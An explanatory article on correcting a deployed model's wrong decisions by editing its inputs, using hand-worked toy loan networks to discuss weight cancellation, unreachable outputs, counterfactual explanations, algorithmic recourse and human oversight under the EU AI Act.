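# Correcting a deployed model's wrong decisions by editing its inputs

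## What does it mean to correct a model through its inputs?

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers, called weights, that it learned in training. Banks use neural networks to score loan applications, hospitals use them to flag suspect regions in scans, and the language models behind chatbots are very large neural networks. All of them sometimes make wrong decisions. Correcting a model through its inputs means changing the inputs so that it makes the right decision, without changing its weights. Fixing a mistyped income on a loan application is an input edit, and so is rewording a question to a chatbot.

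Most people who notice a model's wrong decision can only edit its inputs, because they can't change its weights. Some edits reverse the decision. Others do almost nothing, because weights with opposite effects offset each other (cancellation). Some edits also reverse the decision for reasons unrelated to whether it was right.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take an invented network that decides on loans. It has three inputs: the applicant's monthly income in thousands of euros, the number of payments the applicant has missed, and the number of pets in the household. The pets are there because the lender trained the network on a broad customer file, in which pet owners happened to repay a little more often. The network first computes two intermediate values, counting any negative result as zero:

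- A = income + 0.5 × pets
- B = 3 × missed payments − income

The score is A − B, and the network approves the loan if the score is 2 or more.

The multipliers in these formulas are the weights, which are the same for every applicant. A and B are activations, which the network computes anew for each application and does not keep. The output is the score and the approval or refusal that follows from it. An applicant with an income of 2, one missed payment and no pets gets A = 2 and B = 1, which gives a score of 1 and a refusal.

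Real networks do this kind of arithmetic on a larger scale. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model by current standards, has 32 layers with 9,216 neurons in each layer's main processing block. The model therefore computes about 295,000 neuron activations in these blocks for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

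A model is deployed once an organisation uses it on real cases. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes this stage using two roles from the European Union's AI Act. The provider develops the system and stays responsible for it until it goes out of service. The deployer uses it under its own authority, as a bank does with a scoring system it has bought. A deployed model is usually also frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed during use and change only if the provider releases an update.

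### Four places to intervene

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit from IBM Research, sorts the ways of controlling a language model by where they act. It writes the unaltered model as $p_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\theta$ is the weights. A person can alter the prompt, giving $p_\theta(\sigma(x))$; replace the weights, $p_{\theta'}(x)$; adjust the activations while the model runs, $p_\theta^h(x)$; or change the output, meaning how the model's probabilities become text, $d(p_\theta)(x)$. The scheme also works for the loan network if changing the output includes a person overruling the result.

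Suppose the bank's records are wrong and the refused applicant never missed a payment. A change at any of the four places could then get the loan approved.

| Place | Change in the loan network | New score | Who can normally do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Missed payments corrected from 1 to 0 | 2 | User or operator; the applicant only by asking |
| Activations | B overwritten with 0 during this run | 2 | Developer, or anyone who runs a model with published weights |
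| Weights | The multiplier 3 lowered to 2 | 2 | Developer; sometimes an operator, through fine-tuning |
| Output | Loan officer replaces the refusal | still 1 | Operator's staff |

The result for this applicant is the same in every row, but the results for other people differ. With the lower multiplier, the bank will also approve an applicant who has the same income and really did miss a payment. The officer's override leaves the false record in the file, so this applicant's next application will fail as this one did. Overwriting B works only as long as someone keeps doing it. Miehling and colleagues call such changes "ephemeral", and the Qwen study likewise notes that removing its intervention restores the original model.

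Access to a model drops quickly with distance from its developer. Anthropic's constitution for the Claude models distinguishes Anthropic, the developer, from the operators who build products on its programming interface and the end users of those products. An operator can typically write standing instructions and decide which documents the model receives, while a user types into the finished product. Operators and users mostly can't use methods that work on a model's internals. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these methods need direct access to weights and activations, which restricts them to models whose weights are public. The paper adds that even with access, a person needs specialist knowledge of the model's internals and the software.

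The person affected by a model's decision may have no contact with the model. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian telephone operator had refused a customer a contract because of another company's automated credit assessment. She could not edit any of the inputs and did not know what had counted against her. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the explanation owed to her must let her understand which of her data were used in the decision and how. It suggested that one suitable way is to tell the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The ruling entitles her to information about input edits, which she can use to dispute a record, but it does not let her make the edits herself.

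### Repairs, additions and forcing edits

Input edits differ in how they relate to the facts. A repair replaces a false value with the true one or fills in a missing one, as when the bank deletes a wrongly recorded missed payment. An addition supplies information or instructions that the model did not have. For example, a user tells a chatbot which country's law applies, or an operator stores a note that the model will receive with later questions. The loan network can't take additions because it accepts only three numbers. A forcing edit is made by searching for any input that produces the wanted output, whether or not that input is true.

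A forcing edit, such as adding pets, can get an applicant approved who should be refused. Suppose a second applicant has the same figures as the first (income 2, one missed payment, no pets), but this time the record is accurate and the lender has good reason to refuse. If the applicant claims two pets, A rises to 3, B stays at 1, the score reaches 2 and the network approves, even though the applicant is no more likely to repay.

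*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) studied this tactic, using the number of pets on a loan application as its example. Its method, LowProFool, mostly falsifies fields that look unimportant, so a person checking the application is less likely to notice. In the paper's experiments, these edits fooled the models at a high rate. Computer scientists call inputs altered to fool a model adversarial examples.

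You can't tell a repair from a forcing edit by the numbers alone. Raising the income from 2 to 2.5 in the same application also brings the score to 2. If a clerk had mistyped the salary, that edit is a repair. If the applicant has since found better-paid work, it is what researchers call recourse: a change that the affected person can make and that reverses the decision. If neither is true, the edit is a lie. The network computes the same score in all three cases, so only someone who knows the facts can tell them apart.

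König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance from improvement. An action leads to acceptance if it reverses the model's prediction, and to improvement if it changes the real state that the model is meant to predict. For example, if a hospital screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms, a visitor who takes cough drops may pass the screening but is just as infectious. They argue that earlier methods for recommending changes aimed only at acceptance and could therefore recommend fooling the predictor. A lender that promises to honour such changes has made "a binding commitment to misclassification". If it makes no promise, applicants may work on changes that won't count under the next version of the model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) adds that as people game a deployed model, it becomes less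 accurate and its owners have to redesign it, so the changes that applicants need to make keep shifting.

König and colleagues concede in a footnote that gaming may be justified when the predictor's task is itself morally questionable. A forcing edit can also produce the right decision. The first applicant, whose missed payment was a bank error, could have falsely claimed to have two pets and received the loan they were due. But the file would then contain two false entries instead of one, and nobody would have learned what had gone wrong.

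Even a truthful edit that corrects the model's decision gives only limited information about the fault. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, defines an input token edit as a change to the text before the model runs. Such an edit can show whether the output is sensitive to that part of the text, but not where in the network the information matters or how the model uses it.

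### What counts as a successful correction

Reversing one decision is the least that a correction must do. Six questions allow a comparison of input edits with the other remedies:

1. Is this case fixed? The output must change, and it must change to the right answer, which someone has to establish independently of the model.
2. Does the fix generalise to other cases with the same fault? Correcting one false record helps one applicant. If a faulty data feed gave a thousand people a missed payment, 999 refusals remain.
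3. Is it local, in the sense that decisions which were already right stay as they were? Lowering the multiplier from 3 to 2 fails here.
4. Does it last? A corrected database entry persists, while an instruction typed into a chat normally ends with the chat. An update to the weights can undo either one's effect.
5. What does it cost, in money and computation but also in the time of whoever has to find the edit and check it?
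6. Who can apply it?

Generalisation and locality often conflict. Removing pets from the formula (changing 0.5 to 0) deals with every false pet claim at once, which editing individual applications cannot do. But it also changes the score of every honest pet owner, and the lender has to check whether those changes are improvements.

Orgad and colleagues ask for similar evidence from anyone who proposes changing a model based on its internals. They say the intervention should leave unrelated abilities intact, and the finding behind it should hold beyond the setting researchers studied. They also want a comparison with plain prompting and fine-tuning, because researchers too often compare methods based on internals only with each other. This comparison is relevant here because prompting is an input edit that nearly everyone can make. Their "generalisation" is broader than the one in the list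 because it includes transfer to other models, which may not matter to a bank with one scoring system.

### Why oversight depends on it

Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and intervenes when it threatens to do harm. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control (which a person too tired to concentrate lacks) and intentions that fit the role.

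Causal power is the power "to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". How much is sufficient depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a ranking and report the problem to the provider. A control that only seems to make a difference, such as a broken stop button, is a pseudo-option and never suffices. A working option counts as real even if it is unattractive. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which interventions exist and what each would do.

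Sterz and colleagues illustrate causal power mainly with stop buttons and overrides, but their definition applies equally well to an editable form. A loan officer has causal power over a decision if she can correct the missed-payments field and her correction changes the score. If the model's weights cancel her correction, the form is a pseudo-option. The pets field does give her power over the outcome, but if she doesn't know why the score moved, she can't tell whether she has corrected an error or introduced one.

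Later work has mostly kept the four conditions and asked who must meet them and when. The experts at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl adopted all four, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. The same report notes that the AI Act does not require private end users to oversee AI systems, so a patient who corrects a mental health chatbot in mid-conversation is not its overseer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stresses that understanding and control achieve little if the overseer does not stay motivated.

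Baum and Laux distinguish interventions by their timing. An overseer who intervenes before an output takes effect can change that decision. One who reviews logs each week can change only future decisions, for example by triggering retraining, and one who sets limits in advance shapes what the system may do without intervening in individual cases. Under this scheme, repairing a loan application before the bank sends its answer is the first kind of intervention, and an operator's standing instruction to a language model is the third. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns the work to separate layers of an organisation. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient in real time, while a system designer watches for drift over many cases and eventually retrains the model. A hospital that has only the radiologist can correct individual reports without ever fixing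 the fault that causes the errors.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, put more weight on understanding. They write that an overseer generally has to know a system's inputs, outputs and components, and how it responds to different classes of change. Without that knowledge, a human in the loop can give only the appearance of oversight to an essentially automated process. Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

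These arguments about what oversight requires don't establish whether a given edit box meets the requirement. The loan officer can test her own network one application at a time by changing the entry and checking the score. To know in advance which entries can change the score, and by how much, someone has to examine the weights.

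## When do the weights cancel an input edit?

An input edit can cancel out when it reaches the output by several routes, each with its own weights. In small networks, you can work out by hand whether it does.

### One decision

Take another invented lender, which scores applicants with a single weighted sum and approves them if the score is above 0:

score = 3a − 3b + c − 1

Here a is the number of years the applicant has worked for her current employer, b is the number of years she has lived at her current address, and c is 1 if someone guarantees the loan and 0 if not. An applicant with a = b = 1 and no guarantor scores −1, so the lender refuses her.

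If she waits, a and b both rise by one every year. The rise in a adds 3 to the score and the rise in b subtracts 3, so after twenty years the score will still be −1. Correcting a alone does work. If she had really been with her employer for two years, a clerk can change a from 1 to 2, which raises the score to 2.

An edit that adds Δa, Δb and Δc to the three inputs changes the score by 3Δa − 3Δb + Δc, so it has no effect when that sum is zero. Any weighted sum of two or more inputs has edits like this, and they are a problem only when they are the only edits a person can make.

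If the weight of b changes from −3 to −2.9, the applicant's score starts at −0.9 and rises by 0.1 a year, so she has to wait more than nine years. If a could rise alone, it would need to rise by only a little over 0.3, which would take about four months.

Training can easily produce such weights. If a and b were equal in every training record, an example of what statisticians call collinearity, then 3a − 2.9b and 0.05a + 0.05b would both come to 0.1a, and the data would not show which pair of weights is right. Many training procedures penalise large weights, however, and so favour the second pair. When the clerk corrects a from 1 to 2, the model with the first pair raises the score to 2.1 and approves the loan, while the model with the second raises it only to −0.85 and refuses.

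### Outputs that no input can reach

A network with two outputs can rule out a combination of decisions altogether. Suppose a bank approves a loan if y1 is positive and a credit card if y2 is positive, where

- y1 = x1 − x2
- y2 = x2 − x1

For every input, y2 is the negative of y1, so the bank can approve a customer for the loan or the card, but not both. In the terms used for frozen models, approval of both is not a reachable output, meaning that no permitted input produces it. Changing one weight is enough to make it reachable. If y2 = x2 − 0.5x1, then x1 = 4 and x2 = 3 give y1 = y2 = 1.

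A linear layer computes $y = Wx + b$, where $W$ is a table with one row of weights for each output and $b$ is a list of constants. Every output is reachable if and only if $W$ has full row rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the other rows. In the bank's first network, the rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the second is −1 times the first. A dependence like this between rows also constrains the outputs, which is why y1 + y2 is always 0. A layer with more outputs than inputs cannot have full row rank, so some of its outputs are always unreachable.

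The last layer of a language or translation model may turn about 1,000 activations into scores for 30,000 tokens, so it can't produce most combinations of scores. This usually does no harm, because the model only needs the right token to have the highest score. But some tokens may be unable to get the highest score. For example, suppose four tokens have scores x1, x2, −x1 − x2, and 0. The first three scores add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or more, and the fourth token can never score higher than all the others.

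In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) checked seven language models and 143 translation models for tokens that can't get the highest score whatever the activations are. For each token they searched for activations that would give it the highest score, and where a quick search failed they used an exact method to prove whether any existed. They found no such tokens in the language models. Thirteen of the translation models, all from one family of 32, had some, but these were mostly single characters and garbled fragments that hardly affect a translation.

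These models are old now, and the check covered only the last layer. It allowed every activation to take any value between −100 and 100, whether or not the earlier layers could produce that combination from a real sentence. A token that passed could therefore still be impossible to produce, and Grivas and colleagues acknowledge that some tokens may be very hard to produce even though the last layer permits them.

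### Cancellation along a hidden path

The loan network with the pets used ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative intermediate values to zero. With ReLU, a network can cancel an edit for one applicant and pass it on in full for another.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a very small network to show this. It computes the smaller of two inputs:

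min(i1, i2) = i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2)

Suppose a lender limits a loan to the smaller of two amounts, one based on income (i1) and one based on collateral (i2).

| i1 | i2 | ReLU(i1 − i2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Raising i1 from 3 to 5 adds 2 along the direct path and subtracts 2 along the hidden path, so the output stays at 1. Raising i2 from 1 to 2 instead doubles the output. For an applicant with i1 = 1 and i2 = 3, only raising i1 increases the output. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly, is zero for whichever input is larger. This affects the many methods that follow the gradient to find the smallest effective edit.

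The same paper describes saturation, in which an edit fails even when there are no opposing weights. Let i1 and i2 be two fraud warnings on a customer's file, with h = ReLU(1 − i1 − i2) and y = 1 − h. With both warnings present (i1 = i2 = 1), y is 1, and it drops to 0 only if both are deleted. If both warnings are false, a clerk who corrects only the first sees no change and may wrongly conclude that it never affected the output.

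Whether a hidden path can cancel every change depends on how large its contribution can grow. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study networks for which every output has some input that produces it, a property called surjectivity. Many modern networks consist of blocks of the form

$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$

where LN, layer normalisation, rescales the input so that its size stays within fixed limits before $f$ processes it. The contribution of $f$ therefore never exceeds some bound, while $x$ itself can be as large as you like. In the min network the hidden path grew as fast as the direct one and could always offset it, but a bounded path can't keep up. With a single number the consequence is easy to see: a continuous function that always stays within a fixed distance of x must pass through every value as x runs from very negative to very positive.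 Jiang and Haghtalab prove the same for any number of dimensions, using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

The proof shows only that an input exists, and finding it may be infeasible. It also assumes someone can freely set the numbers entering the network. A chatbot user can't do this because each token stands for a fixed list of numbers, so the paper says its theorems do not directly apply to prompts.

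A plain two-layer ReLU network has no such guarantee. For example, the output −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) is never positive, so a lender that approves only positive scores would refuse everyone. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) studies how hard it is to detect this in networks with one output. If the network has no added constants, multiplying every input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. So if one positive output is reachable, all positive outputs are, and likewise for negative ones. An input with a non-zero output is quick to find if one exists. The next step is to decide whether any other input gives an output of the opposite sign, and the paper's method for this is practical only if the network has few inputs or few hidden units.

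### Important features and effective edits

People who want to know which input to change often consult an importance score, a number that measures how much each input contributed to the result. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show that such scores can point to the wrong edit. They examine Shapley values. The calculation starts with every input at a default value and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the change in the result when that input is switched, averaged over every possible order of switching.

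One of their examples has three features that can each be 0 or 1, and it approves if the score is at least 1:

score = A1 + A2 − 2A1A2 − A1A3 − A2A3 + 3A1A2A3

With all three features at 1, the score is 1. Changing A3 to 0 reduces the score to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which reverses the decision. Yet the Shapley value of A3 is 0. Of the six possible orders for switching on the features, switching on A3 raises the score by 1 in two, lowers it by 1 in two and doesn't change it in the other two, so the effects average to 0. A1 and A2 each have a Shapley value of 0.5, and changing either of them also reverses the decision, so all three edits are equally effective.

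The opposite error occurs with A1 + A2 + 10A1A3 + 10A2A3 and the same threshold. With all features at 1, the score is 22, and A3 has the highest Shapley value, 10, compared with 6 for each of the others. But setting A3 to 0 only lowers the score to 2, which is still an approval. Only changing A1 and A2 together reverses the decision. Calculating Shapley values for the decision instead of the score fixes this, because A3 then gets 0. This doesn't help with the first function, where the score and the decision are always the same number.

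Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed these functions, but they found similar behaviour with real data. They trained a model on loans from Lending Club and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 23%. Two of the refused applicants had the same most important features. For one of them, six minimal sets of features reversed the decision when changed to the average customer's values. For the other, fifteen did, and only one set worked for both applicants. Either lowering the loan amount or raising the income was enough for the second applicant. When the lender became slightly stricter, that applicant needed both changes, but the importance of each feature stayed at 0.5. The researchers don't fault Shapley values themselves, since their inventors meant them to explain predictions, not decisions.

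Its own lists of edits should also be checked against what applicants can do. All the loans ran for three years at 13% interest, so the monthly instalment was a fixed share of the amount borrowed. One listed edit lowers the first applicant's loan by $16,122 but leaves the instalment unchanged, which is impossible. Here the omission is harmless, because a lower instalment also favours approval. If the weights on loan amount and instalment had opposite signs, an edit that worked in the calculation could fail at the bank.

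### Breaking a balance inside the network

Someone who can overwrite activations directly can undo a cancellation that ordinary inputs never disturb. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, construct a layer that computes

y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4

from four activations, with a decision that depends on whether y is positive or negative. For every input in the data, h1 equals h2. The two cancel, and y is simply the average of h3 and h4. One input gives the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1.

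Suppose a researcher copies h2 from the second run into the first, a common technique called activation patching. The activations become (1, 3, 1, 1), y falls to −1 and the decision flips. She might conclude that the network uses h2 to decide, although h1 and h2 cancel each other out in normal use.

Grant and colleagues call such offsetting parts balanced subspaces and consider them unlikely in practical models. When a linear layer produces h1 and h2, they can offset each other on all inputs only if one's row of weights is an exact multiple of the other's. They allow for an exception when the inputs vary in fewer ways than the number of fields would permit. For example, suppose h1 = x1 + 2x2 + 5x3 and h2 = x1 + 2x2 − 4x3. The rows differ, but if x3 is 0 in every existing record, h1 and h2 are always equal. The first person to enter a 1 in x3 changes y by 9, a large effect that no past record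 revealed.

Balanced subspaces are a side point in the paper. Its main finding is that interventions on activations often create combinations that the network does not produce by itself. The paper tests three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, rebuilding activations from a small set of learned features, and swapping selected parts of the activations between two runs. With all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

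Such a difference can be harmless. If a change $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, it doesn't affect the next layer's result. But Grant and colleagues also construct a network in which the first method flips a decision by switching on a hidden unit that stays at zero for every natural input. When another part of the network supplies a certain extra signal, the same intervention produces a third, unintended class. To keep altered activations close to natural ones, they tried adding a term to the third method's training. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small amount of this term narrowed the gap between altered and natural activations without making the intervention less accurate. They caution that a narrower gap does not rule out hidden pathways.

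After an input edit, the network computes all its activations from the edited input, which gives some protection against impossible combinations such as h1 = 1 and h2 = 3. The protection is weaker if the edited input is unlike anything in the training data, as with the first entry in x3.

### How common is cancellation?

An exact cancellation requires weights that match exactly, and nearly all weights do not. Control theory has worked out this argument for systems that change over time. A system is controllable if someone who pushes on part of it can bring the whole to any chosen state. Menara, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *On Structural Controllability of Symmetric (Brain) Networks*, describe a network of brain regions by

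$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + bu(t)$

where $x(t)$ is the state of all regions at time $t$, $A$ contains the strengths of their connections, $u(t)$ is the push from outside and $b$ marks the region that receives it. For any given pattern of connections, either no choice of strengths makes the network controllable or almost every choice does. The network is uncontrollable only where a certain polynomial in the strengths equals zero. Unless such a polynomial is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a thin set, like a curve on a sheet of paper.

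In their example, region 1 receives the push and connects to regions 2 and 3, which also connect to each other. The polynomial is a23(a12² − a13²), where a12 is the strength of the connection between regions 1 and 2, and so on. If a12 = a13, regions 2 and 3 always receive the same push from region 1, so if they start from rest they can never reach different values. Changing either of these two connections even slightly restores control. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), a review of the field, also treats the exceptions as pathological cases that disappear when the weights change slightly. Controllability for almost all weights is called structural controllability.

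A trained feedforward network, such as a loan scorer, passes one input once through a series of layers, while a dynamical system receives a new push at every step and applies the same weights each time. The theory covers linear systems, but the loan scorer contains ReLUs, which are nonlinear. Its weights also aren't drawn at random, and training can make them depend on one another. Menara and colleagues needed a new proof for brain networks because the classic theorems assume that each weight can vary independently, whereas the connections in these networks have the same strength in both directions. The comparison works better for a single linear layer. Jiang and Haghtalab observe that non-invertible matrices take up no volume in the space of possible weights, so trained models almost never contain one.

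ReLU networks can have unreachable outputs without any exact match. The score −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) stays at or below zero if you change its weights to −1.01 and −0.9. The fourth token in the earlier example still can't win if its weights shift slightly from (0, 0). Both outcomes occur for a nonzero share of the possible weights, so the argument from thin sets doesn't rule them out. The evidence that unreachable tokens are rare comes from the search by Grivas and colleagues and from their simulations. Based on the simulations, they expected no unreachable classes among 10,000 with random weights once the layer had more than about 30 input activations. The layers they tested had at least 256.

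Near-cancellation is a more serious practical problem, because it survives small changes to the weights. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) criticise structural controllability on similar grounds in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. They argue that most real networks pass the test with a single input, so passing it is not very informative, and that it matters more whether a system is almost uncontrollable. For example, if the bank's two outputs are y1 = x1 − x2 and y2 = x2 − 0.99x1, the weights have full row rank and every output is reachable. But to make both outputs equal to 1, the customer needs x1 = 200 and x2 = 199, compared with 4 and 3 when the weight of 0.99 was 0.5. If x1 is the number of people in a household, no customer could make that change, so the theorem is of no practical use.

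When an input can take only certain values, an edit with a weak effect may not change the decision. The applicant who was waiting for her loan could find a guarantor, which would change c from 0 to 1. With the original weights of 3 and −3, her score would then be 0, and the lender requires more than 0. A value of c above 1 would get her approved, but the form accepts only yes (1) or no (0).

*Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) offers a way to check such cases without inspecting the model's weights. The method lists every set of values a person could reach, given which features are fixed or tied to others, and then runs the model on each one. If the applicant can wait zero to five full years and may or may not find a guarantor, the list has twelve entries. With weights of 3 and −3, all twelve lead to a refusal. With 3 and −2.9, the six entries with a guarantor lead to approval, including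 the one in which she doesn't wait.

The same list works for any model that uses those features, so an auditor can also use it to test a lender's next model. If the list is too long to complete, the auditor can still confirm that a way to approval exists by finding one, but can't conclude anything from finding none. Nobody can complete the list for a chatbot, because its possible inputs include every text a user might type, so a long run of failed prompts doesn't prove that no prompt would work.

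## How is the input change that reverses a classifier's decision found?

A loan scorer is a classifier, meaning a model that sorts each case into one of a few classes, here approval and refusal. An auditor can try out twelve possible futures for one applicant, but a form with twenty fields has far too many combinations, so a program has to search for the useful ones. Researchers state the search as an optimisation problem. For a model $f$ and an applicant with data $x$, the task is to

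minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

where $a$ is a change to the data and $A(x)$ is the set of changes permitted for that applicant. The answer is the smallest permitted change that moves the score across the threshold.

### Searching with the weights held fixed

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, solve this problem with the tools that train neural networks. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Their method holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It looks for the new input x′ that minimises

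λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises the gap between the model's score and the target score y′. The second penalises distance from the original application, and λ sets the balance between them. The program starts from random values and raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. It repeats the search from several starting points because a search can get stuck, and the runs may give several usable edits. Wachter and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, a statement that the score would have been different if these fields had held those values and everything else had stayed the same.

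The choice of distance determines what kind of edit the search returns. Wachter and colleagues trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the admission test (LSAT) and their race. Models trained on this dataset pick up a bias against Black students. The researchers then searched for changes to a student's inputs that would bring the predicted grade to the average. One Black student had a grade average of 2.4 and an LSAT score of 28.5. With squared differences as the distance, the search returned 2.6, 28.6 and a race of −0.4, where 0 meant white and 1 meant Black.

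When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1 for race, the search changed the student's race to white and raised the grade average to 4.8. Grade averages span a much smaller range than test scores, so even an absurd change in them counted as small. The researchers then divided each change by the typical spread of that field and added up the absolute values, which favours edits to few fields. With this measure, the search left the grade average at 2.4, raised the LSAT score to 35.8 and again changed the student's race to white.

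The student can't act on that edit, but it shows an auditor that this prediction depends on race. An edit that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race had no effect. Wachter and colleagues also note that attackers use the same calculation to produce adversarial examples. The distance measures attackers use usually favour tiny changes to many inputs, which are hard to notice and make poor explanations.

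Even when the distance measure favours few changes, the edits can alter many fields. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to 5,000 home-equity credit applications with 22 fields each. On average the edits changed 1.5 fields for a model built from decision trees, 2.5 for a linear support vector machine, 4.9 for a logistic regression and 8.9 for a small neural network. The four models were about equally accurate, at 71% to 74%. Giving influential fields more weight in the search reduced the number of fields changed by 11% on average, but the edits for the neural network still changed 8.3 fields.

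Part of this length probably comes from the search. A logistic regression decides using a weighted sum, so under this distance the smallest edit that reverses its decision changes a single field, unless that field reaches a limit. The average of 4.9 fields therefore suggests that the program often stopped before finding the smallest edit. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, Mazzine Barbosa De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) puts the number of proposed methods for finding such edits at over 300. *RecourseBench* (2026) is a framework for evaluating these methods reproducibly.

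### Proving that no change exists

A search can fail to find an input change that reverses a decision even when one exists. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) presents a method for linear classifiers that can prove whether such a change exists. The method lists the permitted values for each field. For example, the number of credit cards must be a whole number, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and nobody can become younger. Together with the model's weights, these lists form an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem for which good solvers exist. In the paper's experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest change or prove that there was none.

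The method measures the cost of a change in percentiles. A cost of 0.20 means that the applicant must move at least one field past 20% of the population, for example from the middle of the income distribution to the 70th percentile. Running the solver repeatedly produces a list of alternatives. One person whom a model refused credit could get it by making a latest payment of $790 instead of nothing, or by paying $515 and having one more month with a zero balance.

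Ustun and colleagues first audited models trained on data from 30,000 credit card customers. Developers often add a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, so that the model uses fewer fields. Strengthening this penalty hardly changed the test error, but it nearly doubled the median difficulty of reversing a decision, from 0.20 to 0.39, and left some people with no way to be approved. The obstacle was a field that recorded whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with a field for recent defaults, which can change over time, though applicants cannot make this change to the model themselves.

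A second audit compared a model trained on 112,500 people with one trained on the same data without anyone under 35. Both models approved 10% of people. For young adults, the median size of the input change needed to reverse a denial was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

These figures probably understate the difficulty. The audit treated every field except age and number of dependants as changeable, including the count of past late payments, which nobody can undo. For one 28-year-old whose record showed no payment 60 to 89 days late, the first model's list of changes included making one, because the model's weights counted such a delay in the person's favour.

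A third audit found that the effort needed to reverse a decision could differ between men and women with similar predicted risk, even though the model did not use gender. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) addresses this problem for lenders that want to equalise that effort during training. According to its review of the field, work that combines such training with realistic credit data and an analysis of the lender's risk and profit is still relatively underdeveloped.

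### Networks as linear pieces

Ustun and colleagues' proof applies only to a classifier that uses a single weighted sum. A ReLU network uses many, one for each pattern of hidden units that are on (positive) or off (zero). In *Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections*, Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh (2018) use this structure to search for an input change one pattern at a time.

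In the loan network with the pets, the refused applicant has an income of 2, one missed payment, no pets and a score of 1, and needs a score of 2. If only income may change, the score while A and B are both on is income − (3 − income), or 2 × income − 3, which reaches 2 at an income of 2.5. B switches off at an income of 3, and from there the score equals the income. Incomes from 2.5 to 3 therefore form one approved region, and incomes above 3 form another. The regions meet at 3, where the network also approves, so any income of 2.5 or more would reverse the refusal.

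For a large network, the program does the following:

1. It chooses a few fields that may change and holds the others fixed.
2. It looks for a single change that reverses the decision, by repeatedly nudging the permitted field with the strongest effect. The technique comes from research on adversarial examples.
3. It records which ReLUs are on and off for the changed input. One linear inequality per ReLU keeps that pattern in place, and one more requires the score for approval to exceed the score for refusal. The network approves every input that satisfies all of them, so the program has checked a whole region at once.
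4. It flips one ReLU in the pattern and asks a solver whether the border with the neighbouring region contains an approved input. If so, the two regions connect, and it adds the neighbour. It continues until it finds no more neighbours or reaches a limit, normally 100 regions. It can't check every pattern, because 1,000 ReLUs allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.
5. It places a triangle or box inside the combined regions and enlarges it as far as it can.
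6. It repeats this for other choices of fields and returns the result closest to the original input.

Zhang and colleagues want the correction to be minimal, stable and symbolic. A minimal correction changes the input as little as possible. A correction is stable if nearby changes also work. For example, if a bank tells an applicant to cut her debt-to-income ratio by 10% and she cuts it by 11%, the bank should still approve her. A symbolic correction is a range described by inequalities instead of a single point, so an applicant can see, for example, how much debt she may carry at each interest rate.

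The program was tested on three networks. The first predicts whether a mortgage applicant will default, and the second whether a theorem is easy enough for an automatic prover. The third predicts whether a line drawing matches a standard picture of a cat. Each test used 100 inputs that the network had rejected. The rejected drawings were made by deleting lines from good ones.

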